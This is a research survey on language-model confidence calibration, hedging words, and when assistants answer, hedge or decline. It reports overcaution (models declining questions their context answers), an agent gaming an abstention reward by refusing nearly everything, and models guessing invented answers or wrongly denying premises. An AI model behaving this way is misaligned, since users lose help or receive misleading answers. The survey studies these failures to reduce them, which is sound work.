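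Qwen3-8B still showed this tendency after training with RLCR. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues add a stage called CalibSFT before reinforcement learning to give the model practice with the whole range of confidence numbers. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are correct, the success rate is 0.6, so the correct responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which keeps the average at 0.6. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from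 the correct ones.

They tested Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of its training, and eight sets of general questions. The table gives the average calibration error and AUROC.

| | Mathematics, error | Mathematics, AUROC | General, error | General, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness-only reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
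| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods without lowering average accuracy. Outside mathematics, the model became much less overconfident, but its error on general questions was still 0.18, twice its error on mathematics. It also became only slightly better at identifying which of its answers to general questions were wrong, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.71.

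### What "likely" means

People usually express doubt in words, and so do most assistants. To check whether an assistant's "likely" is calibrated, someone has to decide what probability it stands for. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier studies. The ratings run from 0% for "impossible" to 99% for "definite", with "tossup" at 50%.

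In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they attach to 11 words such as "unlikely". The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but tended to give higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people, though people disagree widely about that word. The models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do, so if a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient may think the risk is lower than the model's estimate.

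The researchers also tested whether each model used its words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then separately asked what number the phrase stood for. On average, the second number differed from the first by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, which would have done better by answering "50" every time.

These results concern words on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same word a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. The number a model gives for "likely" also doesn't show how often it is right when it uses the word. If an assistant writes "likely" in 200 answers and 130 of them are right, its "likely" answers are right 65% of the time, even if it gives a different number when asked what the word means.

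Duan and colleagues estimate that kind of value with a method called VOCAL. It uses a model's graded answers to find the number for each phrase that best predicts whether the answers are right, and it uses similar phrases to help estimate the numbers for rare ones. The human ratings alone predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers report that using a single response with fitted values was about as informative as sampling several responses.

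Words are also less precise than numbers. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to label its confidence "low", "medium" or "high", its AUROC on mathematics was 0.80, compared with 0.86 for probabilities in steps of one percentage point.

### Retrieving a hedge

A table of fitted values helps software interpret an assistant's words, but a customer who reads "likely" won't have the table. (How people actually read hedges is a separate matter.) The alternative is to change the assistant's words until they convey the right confidence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, describe a system, RALC, that does this in four steps:

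1. It estimates the confidence of the original answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. It corrects the estimate with a formula fitted to answers that the researchers have already graded.
3. It searches a list of hedging phrases, each stored with the range of confidence it conveys, and picks the five that match best.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those phrases as a guide.

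If the original answer is "The shop allows 60 days" and the corrected confidence is about 50%, the system might rewrite the answer as "The shop may allow 60 days."

The name resembles retrieval-augmented generation, but RALC retrieves only phrases, such as "my random guess is" or "without a doubt", and not evidence about the claim. In the example, it would soften the outdated "60 days" without searching for the shop's policy, so the customer would still not learn that the window is 30 days.

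Yeh and colleagues tested the system with five open models and three sets of questions. Agreement among sampled answers was the best source of confidence overall. With it, rewriting cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% when the correction formula came from the same set of questions, and by 30–62% when it came from a different set. However, three small language models, in place of human readers, rated the confidence of each rewritten answer, and the same three had rated the phrases in the list. Their ratings correlate well with people's (0.85), but using the same models to build and evaluate the system gives it an advantage.

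### How well calibrated models are now

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. A human volunteer answered them too, with internet access and one minute per question.

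| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guesses at 25% confidence. Larger models within a family generally did better. Newer models didn't always do better, and Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. The study includes no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1, and both have since had successors.

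The near-tie with the volunteer overstates how well the models judge their confidence, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Judging each answer separately halved the volunteer's score but cut Gemini's by just over a quarter. One volunteer is too few to show how people in general compare.

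Calibration also tends to get worse on unfamiliar questions. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and had it state its confidence before and after reasoning. They rewarded the model for matching the earlier number to its success rate over several attempts and the later number to the result of the attempt it had just made. The table shows the later confidence on mathematics and three other sets.

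| | Accuracy | Error before training | Error after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.67 |

The error was almost as low on science questions. On SimpleQA, where the model could answer hardly any of the questions, its confidence was still off by about 40 points on average. Overconfidence thus remained worst on obscure facts, such as a corner shop's terms, for which an assistant most needs evidence.

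The low error on mathematics would mean little without the AUROC. A method that asked for confidence only beforehand had practically the same error on mathematics, 0.023, but an AUROC of 0.51. Its confidence was nearly constant, like the flat 60% in the earlier jacket example.

### Sure of a claim that nothing supports

All of these methods fit confidence to correctness. The reward depends on whether the answer is right and how confident the model says it is, not on where the answer came from. Suppose the context contains no policy, but the assistant remembers that a national chain allows 30 days, and it is right about such chains 95% of the time. It earns the highest reward by stating "30 days, 95% sure", the same as if it had read the answer in a policy it trusted equally. Its confidence is justified, but the customer has no document to check the answer against.

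The HotpotQA experiment with missing sources also rewarded a model as much for recalling an answer from training as for finding it in a source. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without the sources it needs should answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence or guess with a confidence near zero. Their reward favours the guess, because an honest guess earns *p*² while an abstention counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. SuffiCE and NOVA do vary the evidence during training, but they also grade answers on correctness.

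The same mathematics would work if *z* were 1 only when the context supports the answer. The model would then score highest by stating the probability that a reader could confirm the claim from the context. For the remembered 30 days, that probability should be close to zero, even though the claim has a 95% chance of being true. To convey both probabilities, an assistant would need to learn two numbers, and someone would have to label the training answers for support as well as truth.

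## Choosing to answer, hedge or decline, and what it costs

An assistant that is 70% sure a shop allows 30 days for returns can tell the customer so plainly, hedge or decline to answer. The best choice depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the customer compared with how much a right one would help.

### A threshold for answering

Under the scoring rule that Wu, Liu and colleagues started from, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

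*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the assistant should answer when its confidence exceeds *t* and decline otherwise. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 2.33 points at 0.7, and 9 points at 0.9.

The rule assumes that a customer gains nothing when the assistant declines, which is too pessimistic if the assistant can ask for the policy. If asking is worth 0.2 points on average, an assistant with a threshold of 0.7 should answer only when it is more than 76% confident.

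A hypothetical shopping assistant gets 100 questions about return policies. For 60 of them it has the shop's policy in its context, and 95% of its answers are right. For the other 40 it has only its memory. Its answers from memory are right 90% of the time for the 20 questions about big chains and 50% of the time for the 20 about smaller ones. The last four columns give the total score at different thresholds.

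| | Right | Wrong | Declined | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.7 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only from the context | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| Answers everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 70 | 50 | −50 |
| Also answers about big chains from memory | 75 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 70 | 63 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the context-only assistant and the one that answers everything both score 50. Answering the big-chain questions from memory adds about 13 points, and answering the others from memory subtracts the same amount. The assistant that answers only the big-chain questions from memory therefore scores about 63. The context-only assistant scores the same as this one at a threshold of 0.9 and does better above that, when even a 10% risk of error is too high.

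The extra 13 points depend on how well the assistant separates reliable memories from unreliable ones. It would gain nothing on average if it sorted the 40 questions at random, and 8 points if it put each question in the correct group 80% of the time. The context-only rule therefore makes most sense when an assistant's confidence in its memory doesn't predict whether the memory is right, or when mistakes would do serious harm.

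The formula treats 90% confidence from memory the same as 90% confidence from a document. But a customer can check a quoted policy, so mistakes may do less harm. If customers caught half of the wrong answers before acting on them, the penalty would fall from 2.33 points to 1.17, and the threshold for answers based on a document would fall from 70% to 54%. A developer could reasonably set a lower threshold for these answers than for answers from memory.

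Hedging adds an option between answering plainly and declining. Suppose the customer relies less on a hedged answer, so it earns 0.8 points if right and loses 1.2 if wrong. With these made-up values and a threshold of 0.7 for plain answers, the assistant should decline below 60% confidence, hedge between 60% and 85%, and answer plainly above 85%. It would therefore hedge a 65% guess that it would have withheld if it could only answer plainly or decline. But if customers read "probably 30 days" as "30 days", a hedged mistake does as much damage as a plain one, and hedging has no advantage over answering plainly.

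### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use a threshold of zero, as in the *t* = 0 column. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading is a major reason models still invent answers. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining, so a developer who keeps the version of a model with the highest accuracy will tend to keep one that guesses. In the shopping example, the assistant with 15 mistakes ranks higher on accuracy than the one with five.

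Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has language models grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while an answer with invented facts could get a 5 or 6. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions have no available answer however well a model searches, but that a model can still abstain.

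The grading argument explains why guessing survives later training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces the origin of guessing to pretraining. The paper proves that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

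The 2026 paper also shows that accuracy can be misleading. The researchers asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 obscure factual questions in SimpleQA twice, first without mentioning scoring and then with a note that only fully correct answers earned credit and that the model should therefore guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
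| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the note telling the models to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many mistakes. With the note, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without the note was not due to knowing less. Of every 100 questions that GPT-5-mini answered with the note, it had declined about 62 without it, and only about six of those 62 guesses were right. Declining had therefore lost it very few correct answers. Even so, if 1 point had been deducted for each mistake, both models would have scored below zero without the note, which is worse than an assistant would have done by declining every question.

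Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. To see what difference this makes, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Each cell gives the average score per question, first without this check and then with it.

| | No penalty, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
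|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when mistakes were penalized. Telling the models the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, unlike the small model that Wu, Liu and colleagues had tried to train with varying thresholds, but they still declined far too rarely. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

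The researchers report that the check also helps under an open rubric with no penalty. In that condition, however, they changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, which makes the result less informative than it seems. The experiment shows how different scoring rules would rank a more cautious model. Developers might plausibly respond by building more cautious models, but the experiment didn't test this. The researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could learn to be careful only when a question spells out the penalty.

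### A test with answers newer than the model

A test of the combined rule has to include questions that neither documents nor memory can answer. Such questions are hard to identify because nobody knows exactly what a model remembers. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids this problem by using *Minecraft*, a video game whose developers regularly add new items. Models could search 2,642 Minecraft Wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that those pages answer and 300 about facts from pages editors created later.

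To write an unanswerable question, a language model invented a short scene from randomly chosen old passages. Software then found new passages on similar subjects, and the model asked about a fact in them that the closest old passages lacked. In one example, a player riding a horse across the plains asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the item's wiki page dates from July 2025. A search of the older pages finds leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, each with its own value. A second model checked every question against the old pages, and the researchers reviewed all the unanswerable ones by hand.

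The scenes lead the search towards familiar but unhelpful pages, as a real customer's story might. Removing the scenes raised the average rate of correct abstention across ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%. A test made of bare questions would therefore overstate how often models abstain correctly.

Some of the models might have seen the newer pages in training. To check, the researchers asked the unanswerable questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with 19.8% correct, although its published knowledge cut-off is June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It presumably guessed from how older items work. No model with an unpublished cut-off did better, so the researchers found no sign that the new pages had leaked into training.

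One kind of question in the test is whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. Thakur and colleagues require the model to abstain, since neither its memory nor the old pages establish the answer. That requirement is debatable, because under the threshold rule a model with good reason to be 90% sure of the analogy should offer it, ideally with a hedge. A few of the failures may therefore be reasonable guesses.

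The researchers tested 27 models and ran 13 of them both with and without thinking, the extended reasoning some models produce before answering, for a total of 40 configurations. The instructions allowed models to use their own knowledge and told them to say so if they lacked the answer. With one retrieval, the model received five passages. With repeated retrieval, it judged whether its passages were enough and could ask for up to two more rounds. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations.

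| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Admits that it lacks the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denies that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Gives an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval helped on both kinds of question. Correct abstention rose by a statistically significant amount in 38 of the 40 configurations and fell significantly in none. Retrieving pages about four kinds of horse armour, none of them copper, seems to make the gap easier to notice. The average configuration still failed to abstain 44% of the time when it should have.

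Repeated retrieval significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 configurations and barely improved accuracy. On 1,000 questions with the benchmark's mix, it would add about six right answers and 30 unfounded replies. This is worthwhile only if the penalty for an unfounded reply is less than about a fifth of the reward for a right answer.

Further searching can make an answer worse, as in an example involving the Sulfur Cube, a creature also new to the game. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types of Sulfur Cube. After one retrieval, it correctly answered that the context didn't contain the information. After more rounds, it found a page on the Magma Cube, wrote that the two creatures were the same and answered confidently about the wrong one.

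Part of the damage may come simply from having more text. In a comparison of 11 models, the rate of correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search and 44.9% with repeated retrieval. Rewriting the query and re-sorting the results also lowered the average, from 54.7% to 49.8%, although few of the changes for individual models were significant. Simple keyword search gave the highest rate, 59.4%, but lowered every model's accuracy. Passages that look more relevant apparently make it harder for models to detect that the answer is missing.

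### Denying that the thing exists

When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 armour points. This is premise denial, asserting without adequate evidence that something in the question doesn't exist or didn't happen. A shop's AI assistant could make the same mistake when a customer asks about a holiday returns scheme introduced last week. If its documents don't mention the scheme, the assistant can accurately say "I can't find that scheme in the documents I have", but it can't support the claim that the shop has no such scheme.

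A customer holding a leaflet about the scheme will spot the mistake. Thakur and colleagues worry more about software agents that act on another model's answer, because an agent may have no evidence against the denial.

Which models look careful depends on whether researchers count premise denials as abstentions. With one retrieval, Command A admitted ignorance on 69.7% of unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on only 35.1%. Counting denials as well raises the rates to 72.0% and 73.9%. Newer models do better than older ones under this looser count, but release date makes no significant difference under the stricter one, so some of the apparent progress comes from models that decline misleadingly, by denying the premise. The main finding about retrieval holds under both counts.

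The models' instructions didn't mention that the game might have items newer than the models' knowledge, which may partly explain the denials. The researchers didn't test whether a warning would reduce them. A missing entry can also be evidence that something doesn't exist. If a shop's complete and current list of schemes omits the one the customer mentioned, the scheme probably doesn't exist. The same omission from an undated list is much weaker evidence. If the context includes the list's date, the assistant can at least say, "It isn't in the list from March."

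A model also shouldn't avoid denials altogether, because some premises are false. A good answer to "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is that tigers don't lay eggs. The model has to distinguish a claim that contradicts well-established knowledge from one that is merely new to it.

### Thinking longer and growing larger

Thinking made premise denial more common. Without retrieval, turning it on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points across the 13 models tested both ways. Eight of the drops were significant, and no model improved significantly. When replies to the same questions were compared, 372 changed from abstention to premise denial with thinking on, and 51 changed the other way. Reasoning about an unfamiliar item may lead a model to conclude that the item can't exist, though the experiment didn't examine the reasoning.

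With one retrieval, thinking made almost no difference on average because gains in some models offset losses in others. The six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points, mostly by replacing attempted answers with abstentions, while the other seven models lost 11.6. A developer therefore can't assume that thinking will make an assistant more or less likely to abstain, and has to test each model with the retrieval system it will use.

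Larger open models answered more accurately but weren't significantly better at abstaining. Among all configurations, Qwen3-Next had the lowest rate of correct abstention with one retrieval, at 13.0%. Gemma 4 31B without thinking did well on both kinds of question, abstaining correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable ones and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. The newest commercial model in the study was Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

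### Why studies disagree about searching

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, with and without a search tool that each model could use up to ten times per question. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues give these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative figures. Joren and colleagues had also found that retrieved text made models less likely to abstain.

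One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the average fall in abstention, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight dropped by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

Much of the disagreement comes from the kinds of questions asked. The unanswerable questions in Xie and colleagues' study were about unknown facts ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), had false premises, or were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). A model can often recognize these problems from the question alone, and searching mostly adds material that makes it more likely to answer. Nothing in a question about copper horse armour shows that it is unanswerable, so the model has to find out that the relevant fact is missing, and a search can help.

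Without retrieval, models abstained on over half of the unanswerable questions in one study and 17.1% in the other, which left much more room for improvement in the second. Instructions may also have mattered, since Thakur and colleagues always told models to decline if they lacked the answer, while Xie and colleagues tested such an instruction separately. How the studies treated premise denials can't explain the disagreement, because the benefit of one retrieval in *DECLINECRAFT* remains when denials count as abstentions.

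The studies largely agree on the effect of further searching. As Xie and colleagues allowed o4-mini more searches, up to 19, its accuracy rose quickly and levelled off after about seven, but its abstention rate kept falling. Across all nine models, search also doubled the cost of each correct response, measured by combining tokens with a charge per search. A sensible default would be to search once or twice, then stop unless the new passages are filling a specific gap.

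Whether a model abstains also depends on what its search finds. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Six models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one. The comparison wasn't controlled, so the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13–22% of what the models retrieved. People seldom write pages to record that something is unknown, so a search will usually return more documents that seem to support an answer.

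Earlier conversation can also make a model less likely to abstain. In one test, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question when it followed a series of answerable ones. After a series of unanswerable questions, its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly. A customer who has had several good answers from an assistant may therefore be more likely to get an invented one when the assistant can't answer the next question.

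### The cost of declining too often

Prompting can make models abstain more often with little loss of accuracy. Xie and colleagues tried telling six models that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples of it, and having them judge whether a question was answerable before responding. These methods raised average abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to just under 70%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the prompts are worth using at almost any threshold. If only one question in 50 is unanswerable, they could do more harm than good for users who don't mind an occasional mistake.

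Other models decline even when the context contains the answer. With one retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking had the highest correct abstention rate of the 40 configurations in *DECLINECRAFT*, 87.7%, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. One player asked which creature would scare away a cave spider. The top passage stated that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos, but the model replied that the context didn't contain the answer. With thinking on, it attempted 96.0% of the answerable questions, but its correct abstention rate fell to 73.7%.

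A benchmark can fail to show the loss of correct answers from memory if memory is useless for every question in it. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, each with supporting documents, and created 54 unanswerable versions by removing those documents. They told models to answer from the context and to say so if it lacked the evidence. Pairing the questions is a good test of reading, because the wording gives no clue about which version is answerable. No model scored above 90% across the whole benchmark, which also covers tables, calculations and a few contradictory or incomplete documents. But models can't remember facts about invented companies, so the context-only rule can't lose any correct answers from memory here.

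Thakur and colleagues tested the same sort of rule on questions about a real subject. They gave each model only the top-ranked passage and a context-only instruction from RefusalBench, a benchmark that alters questions and passages to test whether models decline. The nine configurations declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% when the instructions let them use their own knowledge. Models trained specifically to abstain showed a similar tradeoff.

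Most of this declining was consistent with the instruction. For 54% of the answerable questions, the single passage was not the one the question came from, so a model that followed the instruction usually had to decline. But the configuration that declined 78% must also have declined about half of the questions for which it had the right passage, even if it declined every question for which it didn't.

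The number of right answers users lose when an assistant declines depends on how good the model's memory is, as well as on how often it declines. Without retrieval, the average configuration in the main experiment scored 24.3% on answerable questions. If memory does equally well when the right passage is missing, declining those 54 questions in every 100 gives up about 13 right answers and avoids about 36 wrong ones. That is worthwhile at any threshold above roughly 27%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 54.1% from memory, so the same rule would give up about 29 right answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. It would help only users whose threshold is above about 55%, and even they would do better with an assistant that could distinguish its reliable memories from its unreliable ones.

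## Training models to rely on evidence and decline without it

Telling a model to answer only from its context can make it decline questions that the context answers. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the model's own judgement by changing its pretraining, its later training or the way it chooses words.

### Pretraining without names

The most radical approach tries to keep facts out of the weights. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names in the training text with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became "Person74 was born in". A placeholder stands for the same name throughout one document but can stand for another name in the next. The model can follow who did what within a text but has little chance to accumulate facts about anyone.

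The researchers kept ordinary words, numbers and dates. A model trained this way can still learn that a jacket is outerwear and that March has 31 days, which it needs to apply a returns policy. But it can't learn that Marseille is in France, so it can't use Ali's train journey to work out which Paris he lives in. The software that detected names also missed 10–13% of them.

For each of five model designs, the researchers trained one model on ordinary text and another on the anonymized version, with the same settings and amount of data. In the longest run, the ordinary model correctly completed 33.8% of a set of factual statements from memory, while the model trained on anonymized text completed 3.7%. Part of this drop comes from replacing names in the test statements too, since no model could know where "Person74" was born. However, in a shorter run the researchers report the same average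 recall, 2.9%, whether the names were replaced or left in.

The knowledgeless models did better when they had sources. In this comparison, each model received five Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. The questions came from Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA (trivia) and FEVER (claims to check).

| | Score, ordinary | Score, knowledgeless | Declined, ordinary | Declined, knowledgeless |
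|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

Cohen and colleagues describe these as relative gains of 20–25%. That is about right for the first two sets, but the gain on FEVER is only 6%. They also don't report how many of the extra abstentions came when the passages were inadequate. A more informative test let the models decide whether to search. On Natural Questions, the knowledgeless model searched on 56% of questions and gave unsupported answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 41% and 21.5% for the ordinary model.

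Most of the benefit may come from practice on text where memory doesn't help, rather than from the model knowing less. When the researchers continued training an ordinary model on anonymized text, its average score with supplied text rose from 43.1 to 46.8, about three-quarters of the gain from using anonymized text throughout. Yet its recall from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. The researchers didn't compare this with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

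The models tested were far from working assistants. The largest had 3 billion parameters, and the longest run used 20 billion tokens, while commercial models train on trillions. Because the researchers had pretrained the models on so little text, they fine-tuned them separately for each benchmark. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may do better when a search finds nothing useful or the question concerns a well-established fact.

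### Rewarding a judgement about the evidence

Most developers train an existing model further. One method, preference training, uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to give the better one. Song, Sim and colleagues used it for Trust-Align (2025), which favours answers backed by the supplied documents and refusals when the documents lack the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) applies the same method to the combined rule, under which "I don't know" is the preferred reply only when neither the model's memory nor the retrieved passages contain the answer.

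Reinforcement learning instead scores replies that the model writes during training. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores the judgement about the evidence before it scores the answer.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Uses the wrong format | 0 |
| Misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient | 0.5 |
| Correctly reports that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5, plus a bonus for quoting the right evidence and answering correctly |

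After reporting insufficient evidence, the model may still answer from memory. GRACE neither rewards nor penalizes that answer, so it is closer to the disclosure rule than to strict abstention. A reply that reports the policy as missing and then gives "60 days" from memory counts as a success even if 60 is wrong.

To create training examples, the researchers ran several search methods on each question. They made half of the contexts insufficient by replacing the passages that held the evidence, and made sure the other half included it. The table shows how training changed two models. QASPER contains questions about research papers, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from Wikipedia. The untrained models had three worked examples in their prompts.

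| | Correct when evidence is sufficient | Reports insufficient evidence when it is |
|---|---|---|
| QASPER, Qwen3-4B | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| QASPER, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

Llama's result on QASPER is the best evidence for the method, because the model recognized missing evidence far more often and lost almost no correct answers. On HotpotQA, the same training made an overcautious model overconfident, although its overall accuracy rose. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA, an earlier method whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, flagged none of the 204 HotpotQA questions with insufficient evidence.

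### Rewarding a useful explanation

A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this on mostly solvable mathematics problems and some with a missing condition. One problem defines *x* but not *y*, then asks for *x*² + *y*. For such problems, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. A second model checked the explanation against a reference.

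On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. With the penalty for "I don't know", the model declined 20.4% of the solvable questions in the researchers' test, down from 36.2% without it, and its accuracy was 57.2%, up from 46.1%.

The penalty also encourages a model to guess, rather than admit that it doesn't know, when it recognizes that a problem is solvable but can't solve it. Suppose the model has an even chance of being right if the problem is solvable, and could explain the gap perfectly if it isn't. Under this reward, it should decline only if it is more than 60% sure that the problem is unsolvable. The reward trains a model to spot defective questions, which is different from admitting that it doesn't know the answer to a sound one.

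### How a small reward led to near-total refusal

The simplest way to encourage abstention is to give a fixed reward for declining, between the 0 for a wrong answer and the 1 for a right one. In theory, this is equivalent to the threshold rule. If the reward for declining is 0.05, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 5%.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested a reward for declining on a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. Without the reward, the agent learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly. With a reward of just 0.05, it declined 99.9% of them and answered none correctly.

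An untrained agent rarely completes a difficult search, so declining is an easy way to earn some reward. The training algorithm probably made this worse. It scores each reply relative to other replies to the same question and divides by the spread of their rewards, so in a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal scores about 2.65 whether declining earns 0.05 or 0.5. Once the agent stops searching, it no longer finds the correct answers from which it could learn that searching earns more reward.

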